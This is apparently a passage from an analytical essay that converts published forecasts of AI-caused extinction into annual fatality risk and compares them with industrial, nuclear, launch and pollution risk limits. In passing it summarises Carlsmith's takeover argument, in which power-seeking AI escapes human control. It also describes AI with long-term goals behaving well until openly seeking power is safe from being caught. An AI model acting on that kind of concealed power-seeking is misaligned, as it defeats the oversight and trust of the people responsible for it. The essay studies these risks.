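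That study defined its outcome narrowly enough for its forecasts to be converted into fatality risk. Besides extinction, it counted a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either a population below one million or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. At today's population, $1 trillion a year is about $125 per person, so either kind of collapse would presumably kill nearly everyone. With a multiplier close to 1, the concerned group's forecast gives an annual risk of about 1 in 350, and the sceptics' about 1 in 64,000. FRI chose the groups because they disagreed, so these figures show how much informed people can differ, but not how many hold each view.

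### Newer estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In the May and June 2026 wave, FRI asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The median expert gave a 2% chance of this by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid.

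At the minimum multiplier of 0.1, these forecasts convert to about 1 in 37,000 and 1 in 7,000 a year. The second exceeds the intolerable limit even if each catastrophe kills the fewest people the question allows. The risks would be higher if some of the catastrophes were extinctions. In the tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction was a quarter of their median for catastrophe. The same proportion here would raise the risks to about 1 in 11,000 and 1 in 2,200. The new panel's 10% is slightly below the 12% from the tournament's experts, although its members answered after four more years of AI progress and were imagining a rapid scenario. The panels had different members, so the lower figure doesn't show that anyone became less worried.

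The highest estimate to attract wide attention in 2026 came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems follow human values. In a 9 September post responding to a colleague's resignation, he wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces the post.

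Unlike most statements of p(doom), Hubinger's forecast gives both an outcome and a time horizon. He put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, which converts to an annual risk of more than 1 in 95. He considers the risk from existing models low, so he presumably expects most of the danger later in the decade.

His post gives no calculation for the number. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has himself put the risk at 10–20%, told CNN that anyone giving such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". An annual risk calculated from such a guess is no more reliable than the guess.

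### The converted results

In the table, "at most" means the forecast may include outcomes with survivors, which the conversion counts as killing everyone. "At least" means either that the forecaster gave a lower bound or that the conversion uses the 10% minimum for deaths.

| Forecast | Outcome | Probability and horizon | Individual risk per year | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Over 10% in 10 years | At least 1 in 95 | Above the intolerable limit |
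| Concerned group, 2023 | Extinction or lasting collapse | 20% by 2100 | About 1 in 350 | Above the intolerable limit |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 10% in 100 years | At most 1 in 950 | Above the intolerable limit, unless under about 10% die |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment | 5% in 100 years | At most 1 in 1,950 | Above the intolerable limit, unless under about 20% die |
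| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction | 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | Above the intolerable limit |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction and other catastrophes | 12% by 2100 | At least 1 in 2,000 | Above the intolerable limit |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die | 10% by 2100 | At least 1 in 7,000 | Above the intolerable limit |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | Over 10% of people die | 2% by 2100 | At least 1 in 37,000 | Tolerable at the minimum |
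| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction and other catastrophes | 2.13% by 2100 | At least 1 in 14,000 | Tolerable at the minimum |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,500 | Tolerable |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | Extinction or lasting collapse | 0.12% by 2100 | About 1 in 64,000 | Tolerable |

None of these forecasts is in the broadly acceptable region. Even the sceptical group's figure is about 16 times too high. Some estimates are lower. The lowest that Hadshar lists is a 0.0005% chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120, or about 1 in 20 million a year.

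The wording of a question might move answers further than any of these differences between groups. FRI also surveyed members of the public who had been to college, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that their estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how FRI asked. Respondents gave far lower numbers after seeing examples of the odds of rare events. The tolerable band spans only two orders of magnitude, so an effect of that size could move a forecast from above the intolerable limit to well below the broadly acceptable one. The tournament did not test whether the effect was as large among its participants. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity on the tournament's announcement, thought it was probably smaller, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working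 with probabilities.

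## How the choice of period changes the result

A 1% chance of extinction from AI is almost exactly at the intolerable limit if it covers a century, and ten times the limit if it covers a decade.

| Period that the 1% covers | Yearly risk | Multiple of the intolerable limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 4 years (to the end of 2030) | 1 in 400 | 25 |
| 10 years | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 24 years (to 2050) | 1 in 2,400 | 4.2 |
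| 74 years (to 2100) | 1 in 7,400 | 1.4 |
| 100 years | 1 in 10,000 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |

For probabilities this small, doubling the period halves the yearly risk. Forecasters can therefore change their yearly estimate without noticing. Someone who says at the end of 2026 that there is a 1% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2050, and repeats that figure at the end of 2040, has raised their yearly estimate from 1 in 2,400 to 1 in 1,000.

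Spread over a thousand years, the same 1% gives an annual risk well inside the tolerable band, but this makes nobody safer. If all the danger lies in the next ten years, a longer period only adds safe years to the average.

### The tournament's forecasts by period

Most forecasters give a probability for one date, which doesn't show when they expect the danger. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gave probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and Hadshar lists the medians for all three. The participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, so the period to 2030 lasts about eight years.

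If P₁ is the cumulative probability by year T₁, and P₂ the probability by a later year T₂, the average hazard rate between those years is

r = [ln(1 − P₁) − ln(1 − P₂)]/(T₂ − T₁)

The superforecasters gave AI extinction a 0.03% chance by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. That leaves about 0.35% for the fifty years in between, or 1 in 14,000 a year.

| Period | Superforecasters: chance by end of period | Yearly risk | AI experts: chance by end of period | Yearly risk |
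|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2030 | 0.0001% | 1 in 8 million | 0.02% | 1 in 40,000 |
| 2030 to 2050 | 0.03% | 1 in 67,000 | 1.1% | 1 in 1,800 |
| 2050 to 2100 | 0.38% | 1 in 14,000 | 3% | 1 in 2,600 |
| Average, 2022 to 2100 | | 1 in 20,500 | | 1 in 2,600 |

A single average does not show how steeply the risk rises in the superforecasters' forecast. They put the yearly risk until 2030 at an eighth of the broadly acceptable limit. From 2030 to 2100 it averages about 1 in 18,000, which is in the tolerable band, and in the second half of the century it is about 560 times its level before 2030. The experts' forecast peaks earlier. It starts in the tolerable band, rises to more than five times the intolerable limit between 2030 and 2050, and then declines somewhat.

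The two groups' disagreement is also largely about timing. The experts' estimate of yearly risk is 200 times the superforecasters' before 2030, 36 times between 2030 and 2050, and less than six times after 2050.

The same superforecasters expected other dangers to stay much steadier. Their medians for extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, work out to about 1 in 2 million a year up to 2030, 1 in 2 million from 2030 to 2050, and 1 in 1.7 million after that. Their medians for a nuclear catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity work out to 0.06%, 0.07% and 0.04% a year in the same periods. A constant rate fits both of these forecasts fairly well but fits the AI forecast very badly.

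The figure for 2030 could easily have been higher. Few people can tell a chance of one in a million from one in 100,000, yet a median of one in 100,000 would have given a yearly risk of 1 in 800,000, just above the broadly acceptable limit. Including catastrophes short of extinction also puts the risk above that limit. The superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2030. If the non-extinction cases kill only the 10% minimum, the combined individual risk is about 1 in 730,000 a year.

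Under the same assumption, the superforecasters' combined risk is 1 in 20,000 a year from 2030 to 2050 and 1 in 11,000 a year from 2050 to 2100, which is just below the intolerable limit. The experts' figures for the three periods are 1 in 15,000, 1 in 1,400 and 1 in 2,000. These figures are approximate, like the earlier subtractions of medians.

The fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers expected the danger even later. Their median was 0.002% by 2050 and 0.088% by 2100. These figures imply a yearly risk of about one in a million from 2030 to 2050, which is the broadly acceptable limit, and 1 in 58,000 from 2050 to 2100.

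AI has since progressed faster than both groups forecast. Even if the total risk by 2100 is unchanged, more of it could fall before 2050, and the yearly figures for that period would then be too low.

### When the danger falls in a few years

HSE took its benchmarks from hazards that kill people at a fairly steady rate, such as mining, road traffic and faulty wiring, so a ten-year average is a good guide to the risk in any single year. The average is misleading if most of the danger comes during one short period, such as the first years after AI systems become able to overpower their developers.

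If a forecaster expects a 1% chance of extinction this century, all of it between 2035 and 2039, the average risk over a hundred years is about 1 in 10,000 a year. During those five years, the risk is 1 in 500 a year, twenty times the intolerable limit. In the other ninety-five years the risk is zero, so the average doesn't match the risk in any year.

The choice of period affects the forecasts that seemed tolerable when averaged to 2100. The superforecasters' 0.38% would take 38 years to accumulate at the intolerable limit, so if all of that risk falls within a shorter period, at least one year must exceed the limit. For the sceptical group's 0.12% in the 2023 study, the threshold is twelve years.

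A smooth forecast can also hide a short period of high risk, because forecasters don't know when it will come. Suppose the superforecasters expected one dangerous five-year period, equally likely to fall anywhere between 2030 and 2100. Their forecast today would be nearly level, at about 1 in 18,000 a year. Once the period began, the annual risk would be about 1 in 1,300, and a regulator at that time would compare that figure with the limit.

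Some estimates of AI risk count time from the invention of superhuman AI instead of from a calendar date. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* uses precedents for the arrival of superhuman AI to estimate the chance of extinction within ten years of its invention, within fifty years, and over its whole lifetime. When the precedents are known extinction threats such as asteroids, the fifty-year estimate is five times the ten-year one, as expected if the annual risk is constant. When the precedents are earlier inventions that people might have feared would end humanity, the estimate is 3.6% for ten years and 3.9% for fifty.

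Converting the second pair of estimates to annual risk gives 1 in 270 for the ten-year estimate and 1 in 1,240 for the fifty-year estimate. The total risk is almost the same for both, so most of the difference comes from the choice of period. Freitas-Groff calls his exercise rough and the choice of estimate a judgement call, but the gap shows that a constant annual rate can be a poor fit for the risk from a new invention.

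### How nuclear inspectors treat temporary peaks

The risk from a nuclear plant also rises and falls. Suppose a difficult repair raises a neighbour's risk for one week to a rate of 1 in 2,000 a year, five times the intolerable limit. The neighbour's chance of being killed in that week is about 1 in 100,000. If the plant posed no other danger, its operator could schedule ten such weeks a year and still report an annual risk just below the limit.

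ONR doesn't accept this argument by itself. In Principle RF.2 ("Time at risk") of the 2026 draft of its assessment principles, it asks operators to assess and justify each period of heightened risk. It doesn't want the case to rest solely on the period being short, on numerical estimates, or on averaging the risk over a longer time. It also tells operators not to change how often they do something just to lower the annualised figure. Inspectors should be wary of an operator who keeps extending a supposedly short period because the work isn't finished.

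ONR already takes this approach in its October 2025 guidance, which says that it does not generally accept a justification based only on short duration. ONR is even stricter about ageing plants. An operator may argue that an upgrade isn't worthwhile because the plant will soon close, but the closing date must be irrevocable and typically no more than ten years away. The risk must also stay below the intolerable limit. If it doesn't, ONR expects the operator to shut the plant down unless there is no safer alternative.

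However, neither document bans temporary peaks in risk. RF.2 describes them as sometimes unavoidable or even necessary, and allows the annualised risk to exceed the yearly levels for a period if the operator has properly assessed and justified it. The clearest case is decommissioning, when a plant at the end of its life is dismantled. Breaking into an old waste store may increase the danger for a while but remove a hazard that would otherwise last for decades.

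Suppose the store poses a risk of 1 in 20,000 a year to a neighbour. Over fifty years, the neighbour's chance of being killed is about 0.25%. Emptying the store would take two years at 1 in 5,000 a year, which is twice the intolerable limit, and would then end the risk. The neighbour's total chance of being killed would be 0.04%, about a sixth of the chance if the operator did nothing, so a rule that forbade every temporary increase in risk could leave people in more danger. ONR expects operators to make this comparison, and typically rejects a delay in decommissioning if that increase is the only argument for it.

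Besides the comparison, ONR wants the operator to consider safer ways of getting the same result, and to be able to reverse the situation or regain control if something goes wrong. The operator should monitor the plant throughout, in some cases with computer models that estimate the risk from moment to moment.

An AI developer could similarly argue for accepting a few dangerous years if the resulting AI would then protect people from other disasters. As a rough check, the tournament's superforecasters gave a 0.074% chance of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100, and less than 0.02% from pathogens and natural causes together. Eliminating all of these would reduce extinction risk by less than a quarter of the amount they attributed to AI. But they thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, at 4% compared with 2.13%.

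The superforecasters separately estimated a 1% chance of extinction from all causes, well above the sum of their estimates for individual dangers, so AI might be able to remove more risk than those individual estimates suggest. But they didn't estimate how much AI would reduce any of the other dangers. Without that figure, a developer can't show that the reduction would outweigh the temporary risk.

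### Limits for one launch or a whole lifetime

Regulators of other hazards don't always set limits per year. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial rocket launches in the United States, sets them per flight. eCFR's *Safety criteria*, the current federal rule, permits a launch only if the chance of a casualty for any individual member of the public is at most one in a million. The same limit applies separately to each reentry. A casualty means a death or a serious injury, so the rule is stricter than a one-in-a-million limit on deaths alone.

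The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) already had the same limit per launch, but applied it to each hazard separately. The current rule adds together the risks from debris, toxic release and distant blast effects. All launch and reentry licensing has come under the current rule since March 2026 (FAA, 2026).

An operator must also protect the public against high-consequence accidents in every phase of a flight, so a safe cruise over the ocean can't offset a dangerous minute over a town. One way to do this is to show that no reasonably foreseeable failure, in any significant period of flight, would cause more than 0.001 casualties on average if it happened.

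A per-launch limit doesn't cap annual risk, because it doesn't restrict the number of launches. Someone who bore the maximum risk from 100 launches in a year would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a casualty that year. The FAA also limits expected casualties among the whole public to 1 in 10,000 per launch, but the annual total still grows with the number of launches. Walsh reports in *FAA Proposes Streamlining Commercial Space Licensing* that the agency authorised 204 commercial space operations in fiscal 2025 and forecasts 507 a year by 2036. If every operation reached the maximum, the average rate would rise from one casualty every 49 years to one every 20.

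The International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety connected the two kinds of limit when it recommended the same figures. It aimed for a yearly collective risk a third of that which conventional aviation poses to people on the ground, and proposed per-mission limits with that target in mind. These limits meet the target only if the number of missions per year stays close to what the association assumed.

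The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses the same figures as Britain, one in ten thousand and one in a million, but applies them to risk over a lifetime. They come from its 1989 rules for benzene, *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants*. EPA considered a person who breathed the highest concentration of benzene near a plant 24 hours a day for 70 years. It presumed the risk acceptable if that person's chance of developing cancer as a result was no more than about one in ten thousand. It then aimed to bring as many people as possible below one in a million.

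EPA's upper figure of 1 in 10,000 over 70 years averages about 1 in 700,000 a year. That is close to HSE's lower annual figure, although before conversion it has the same value as HSE's upper one. The real gap between the two upper figures is probably wider, because not all cancers are fatal and EPA deliberately calculates a cautious upper bound, while ONR asks for a best estimate.

EPA's figures are also less rigid than they appear. A law passed in 1990 requires the agency to issue standards if the most exposed person's lifetime cancer risk is one in a million or higher. Environmental groups argued that the standards then had to bring the risk below that level. Judge Silberman (2008), writing for a federal appeals court in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, rejected this argument. He held that exceeding one in a million obliges EPA to consider the remaining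 risk, and called that level an "aspirational goal". EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants from Hazardous Waste Combustors* (2026) still uses both figures, and concludes that the existing standards for these combustors leave an ample margin of safety.

Suppose a company is about to switch on an AI system with a 1% chance of causing human extinction. The last column of the table divides that 1% by each limit, without averaging it over a longer period.

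| Limit | Unit | Average per year | A single 1% gamble as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, intolerable: 1 in 10,000 | One year | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| HSE, broadly acceptable: 1 in 1,000,000 | One year | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| FAA, individual: 1 in 1,000,000 | One launch or reentry | Depends on the number of flights | 10,000 |
| EPA, presumptive limit: 1 in 10,000 | 70 years | 1 in 700,000 | 100 |
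| EPA, goal: 1 in 1,000,000 | 70 years | 1 in 70 million | 10,000 |

The gamble's risk is at least a hundred times each of these limits. Only spreading it over a century brings it near the intolerable limit. A person who faced a 1 in 10,000 risk every year for 100 years would have a total chance of death of 1 − 0.9999^100, or 0.995%. The single gamble therefore carries about as much risk as a century at the intolerable limit, which is longer than most people live. At the broadly acceptable limit, that much risk would take about 10,000 years to accumulate.

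### Choosing between an average and a peak

An annual average makes sense for a hazard that continues at roughly the same rate. It is also a reasonable starting point if a forecaster gives no information about timing, because the analyst would have to invent any peak. The average preserves the total risk, which is all someone needs if they only want to know how likely AI is to kill them by 2100.

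The case for examining the worst year rests on HSE's equity principle, that each person has a right to a certain level of protection. A century's average includes low-risk years that many people exposed to earlier, higher risks won't live to see. A person who is 40 in 2026 would be 114 in 2100, so low risks in the 2090s do little to compensate them for high ones in the 2030s. Unlike an industrial accident, extinction would also leave no survivors to benefit from safer years afterward.

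A per-event test is more useful for decisions than an average for the century, because a company can estimate the danger of its next training run or release and decide whether to proceed. But such a test has the same loophole as the launch limit. A hundred releases, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction, together carry about the same 1% risk as the single gamble. A limit for each release would therefore need a second limit on the total over a year or longer.

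Testing the worst year requires more detailed forecasts than most people have given. Even the tournament's figures are averages over periods of eight, twenty and fifty years. If the experts' risk for 2030 to 2050 all fell within five years, the annual risk in those years would be about 1 in 460 instead of 1 in 1,800.

The peak annual risk still can't be lower than the average. The experts' average to 2100 is above the intolerable limit, so the risk in the worst year must be as well.

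## What the forecast is conditional on

A forecast with a clear outcome and period may still be conditional. The most common condition is that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. For example, a forecaster might say, "If we build AGI, there is a 5% chance that it kills everyone." Unless AGI is certain to be built, the overall chance that it kills everyone is lower than 5%.

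### If AGI arrives

The risk from AGI in a given year is the product of two probabilities:

risk in year t = P(AGI arrives in year t) × P(catastrophe given arrival)

The formula assumes that any catastrophe follows soon after AGI arrives. Its result equals an individual's risk of death if the catastrophe kills everyone. For a comparison with a yearly limit, the first factor should be the chance that AGI arrives in year t given that it has not arrived before then.

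Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2050, and a 5% chance of killing everyone if it does. The chance of extinction by then is 2.5%, which over 24 years is about 0.1% a year, or 1 in 950. Annualising the 5% directly gives 0.21% a year, about twice as much. This error grows as the condition becomes less likely. If AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in the period, the result would be about ten times too high.

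The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had no conditional questions about extinction, but a survey of participants afterwards did. It asked them to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070, and defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, or that transform the world as profoundly. Hadshar compares the answers with the same people's forecasts from the tournament:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
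|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Yearly risk | 1 in 35,000 | 1 in 3,900 |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Yearly risk | 1 in 7,800 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%. The 0.225% is lower than the tournament's 0.38% because only some of the superforecasters answered the survey. Averaged over the 78 years from 2022, the median rose from about 3 in 100,000 a year to 13 in 100,000, which is above the intolerable limit of 10 in 100,000. If AGI arrived as late as 2070, the whole 1% would fall in the following thirty years, at about 1 in 3,000 a year.

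A change in the question may explain part of the jump. Tournament participants forecast whether AI would cause extinction, while respondents to the later survey were told to assume AGI and forecast extinction with no cause specified. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median forecast for extinction from all causes by 2100 was already 1%, with no assumption about AGI. The fourfold increase is therefore weak evidence of how much more dangerous they thought AI would be once AGI existed.

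The answers for 2200 also cast doubt on the assumption that catastrophe follows soon after arrival. Two-thirds of the superforecasters' 3% comes after 2100, at least thirty years after AGI has arrived, whereas the experts put nearly all of their 7% before 2100. Where delays matter, the second factor has to be divided up. If a₀ is the probability, as seen from today, that AGI arrives in the year in question, a₁ the probability that it arrived one year earlier, and so on, then

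risk = a₀c₀ + a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + …

where c₁, for example, is the chance that AGI causes the catastrophe one year after arriving. Long delays lower the peak and push it later, but leave the eventual total unchanged.

Both factors also have to refer to the same kind of AI. In the survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. But Hadshar reports a median of 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100 on a tournament question about when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Multiplying the 74.8% by the conditional 1% would combine a loose definition of arrival with a risk estimated for a strict one. The experts' estimate also changed with the definition, falling from 6% to 3% when the survey replaced AGI with AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year.

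### Carlsmith's chain of premises

In his forecast, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith included the probability that powerful AI would arrive, instead of assuming that it would. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he divided one route to disaster by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
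|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands power, and outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
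| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The final 5% is unconditional because the chain starts with whether anyone can build the systems at all, so it can be annualised without adjustment. Over the 49 years from 2021, it comes to about 1 in 950 a year, assuming the catastrophe kills everyone. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to over 10%, or more than 1 in 460 a year, but he did not say in the revised report which premises had changed.

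The probability of catastrophe rises to 8% given the first premise, 25% given the first three, and 38% given the first four. All of these figures follow from the same beliefs, so two people could quote Carlsmith as saying 5% and 38% without either misreading him. Only the 5% belongs in the formula for an unconditional forecast made in 2021. For a reader in 2026 who now regards the first premise as certain and keeps Carlsmith's other numbers, the right figure is 8%.

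Stopping the chain early causes a different mistake. Hadshar lists Carlsmith's 14% beside forecasts of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. But the 14% is the product of the first four premises' probabilities. The fourth premise requires only a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and such an event could kill very few people.

Forecasts can also appear to disagree because they are conditional on different things. The Future Fund, a philanthropic organization that ran a forecasting contest, put the chance of catastrophe at 15%, three times Carlsmith's original figure. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in that contest, points out that the fund assumed AGI had been invented and set no deadline for the catastrophe, while Carlsmith left open whether powerful AI would arrive and stopped at 2070. The fund's number would therefore have been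 higher even if it had agreed with him about everything. Multiplying its 15% by a 39% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 gives 5.8%.

Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can distort the estimate. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each extra premise tends to lower the result. They may also fail to imagine how much the earlier premises, if true, should change their view of the later ones. Carlsmith acknowledges both dangers, and would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that happen without all six premises being true. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objected that the chain assumes safety is the default and disaster requires many steps. If humanity instead has to take many steps to reach a state where catastrophe is very unlikely, the same method would lower the probability of a good outcome.

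Carlsmith's low and high guesses for the premises gave overall probabilities from about 1% to about 40%. Even the low end implies an annual individual fatality risk of 1 in 4,900 if everyone dies. If only half of people die, as in Greenblatt's estimate for AI takeovers, the risk is 1 in 9,800, almost exactly at the intolerable limit.

### When AGI arrives

Forecasts of the first factor diverged widely in 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from April and May in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if so, a median date of 2050. Because that date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about half of 80%, or 40%, rather than 50%. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

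The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, expects something similar much sooner. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. It also forecasts that AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027.

The next table applies conditional risks of 5% and 1% to these forecasts, counting from the end of 2026. The 5% is an illustration, and the 1% is the superforecasters' answer from 2022.

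| Chance of arrival | Yearly risk if 5% given arrival | Yearly risk if 1% given arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 50% over 24 years | 0.11% (1 in 950) | 0.021% (1 in 4,800) |
| About 40% over 24 years (Forecasting Research Institute) | 0.084% (1 in 1,200) | 0.017% (1 in 6,000) |
| 50% within one year | 2.5% (1 in 40) | 0.5% (1 in 200) |
| 35–65% within one year (AI Futures Project) | 1.8–3.3% (1 in 57 to 1 in 31) | 0.35–0.65% (1 in 290 to 1 in 150) |

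Suppose the risk conditional on AGI arriving is 5%. If a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the next 24 years, the average yearly risk is about 0.1%. If the forecaster later gives it a 50% chance of arriving within the next year, the risk for that year is 2.5%, though the forecaster need not have become more pessimistic about AGI itself.

Part of the gap may arise because the two organisations define their milestones differently. The Forecasting Research Institute asks when most of its panellists will agree that a commercially available system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The AI Futures Project requires better performance but sets no conditions about price, public sale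 or the panel's agreement. A company could therefore reach the second milestone with an internal system years before the panel recognised the first. However, the different definitions seem unlikely to explain the whole difference between 2027 and 2050.

Recent evidence favours earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, though AI experts had underestimated it too. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows the same tendency on a small scale. Its median expert expected AI to be able to complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success, by the end of 2026. The evaluator METR measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

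The AI Futures Project was also surprised. Its new dates rest mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI's own contribution. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the probability of an acceleration that large at under 4%. METR's estimate is uncertain too, and METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. In an interview that Wiblin (2026) recorded in July, Toby Ord said that AGI could easily be more than a decade away and that AI improving itself would probably not cause an intelligence explosion.

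The disagreement changes the risk by a factor of about thirty, but every figure in the table is above the intolerable limit. The risk would be at the limit if the chance of catastrophe given arrival were about 0.6%, assuming the institute's 40% chance of arrival by 2050, or 0.02%, assuming an even chance of arrival within a year.

### If nothing has gone wrong so far

A yearly risk is also conditional on survival up to that year. This makes no difference if the hazard rate is constant and known, but if the rate is unknown, each year without a catastrophe is evidence that it is low.

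Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI poses an extinction risk of 0.69% every year, and an 80% chance that it poses none. In the dangerous case, the risk over a century is 50%, so the overall forecast is 20% of 50%, or 10%. The risk in the first year is 20% of 0.69%, or 0.14%.

After t years of survival, the probability of the dangerous case is

q = 0.2 × 0.9931^t / (0.2 × 0.9931^t + 0.8)

and the risk in the following year is q × 0.69%.

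| Years survived | Probability of the dangerous case | Risk in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.14% |
| 25 | 17% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 15% | 0.10% |
| 75 | 13% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 11% | 0.08% |

Annualising the 10% with the constant-rate formula gives 0.105% for every year, about a quarter below the risk in the first year and more than a third above the risk after a century. People alive now face the earlier years, when the risk is higher, so the formula understates their risk, but not by enough to move it into another band.

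In this example, the yearly risk was either 0.69% or zero all along, so survival changes the odds between the two without making the world any safer. Ord makes the same distinction when he revisits his estimates for climate change. People lowered one part of the risk by cutting emissions below what they would otherwise have been, while scientists found evidence that another part, the climate's sensitivity to those emissions, was less bad than they had feared. Only the emissions cuts could be credited to a safety measure.

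Safe years also lower the estimated risk only slowly. In the example, ten of them reduce the yearly risk from 0.138% to 0.131%. More alarming forecasts are easier to test. If the dangerous case meant a 50% chance of extinction within ten years instead of a hundred, the yearly risk would start at 1.3% and fall to 0.7% after ten safe years.

Surviving the years before dangerous systems exist is much weaker evidence of safety. If the risk begins with AGI, surviving until 2026 without it is hardly any evidence about what happens after it arrives. Even surviving the years after that might be weak evidence. Carlsmith notes that AI systems with long-term goals could behave well long after their release, because openly seeking power would not yet be worth the risk of being caught. In that case, a dangerous world and a safe one would look alike for years, and survival would barely change the odds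 of being in one rather than the other.

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* takes the uncertainty about which world we live in much further. It uses a survey of 42 people about a chain of premises based on Carlsmith's. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance that AGI, once invented, would cause a catastrophe. The essay instead modelled the spread of answers, and found it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3%, with a best estimate of 1.6%. One very unlikely premise is enough to make the total risk small, so low-risk worlds are common in such a model, and a few high-risk worlds pull up the average.

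This is a good reason to investigate which kind of world we are in, as the essay recommends, but a poor reason to compare a limit with the risk in the most likely world. In the example above, the most likely risk is zero, yet a person still has a 0.14% chance of dying in the first year. A person's probability of dying is the average of the risks in all the possible worlds, weighted by how likely each world is, so it has to include the dangerous ones.

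### What people do about the danger

HSE took its benchmarks from the death rates of existing industries, which already reflect their guards, inspections and emergency procedures. The benchmarks should therefore be compared with the risk that remains after controls. A forecast that assumes nobody takes further precautions against AI is closer to an estimate of the risk from a reactor without its safety systems, and would nearly always look intolerable.

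Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* is of the risk that remains after allowing for the possibility that humanity will "get our act together". He writes that his figures would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual. He compares this to Russian roulette, saying that humanity was heading for a game with two bullets in the gun and that he expects it to remove one before pulling the trigger. His total for all existential risks this century is one in six, which matches one bullet in six chambers, so the total would be about twice as high without the extra effort to reduce risk.

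Ord gives no business-as-usual figure for AI. If the same doubling applied, his estimate of 1 in 10 over a century would become 1 in 5, and the yearly risk would rise from about 1 in 950 to 1 in 450. That change is within his stated uncertainty. Michael Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020) quotes him as saying that each number could easily be three times too high or too low. Aird thinks even this may be too confident. He also could not tell whether the figure for "unaligned" AI covers deliberate misuse, which would call for different controls than an AI escaping its developers would.

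Carlsmith's forecast also takes into account how people will respond. He expects a good number of "warning shots", early failures that alert people to the problem, before any system does a trillion dollars of damage. This is one reason he gives only 65% to the premise that such damage will occur. He can imagine serious incidents leading to recalls, new laws, international agreements and even worldwide bans on some systems, and his 40% for the next premise allows for the possibility that the world recovers control. He also thinks correction could fail, for example if AI capabilities grow too quickly for anyone to learn from the failures, or if safe systems cost so much more that careful developers lose out to careless ones.

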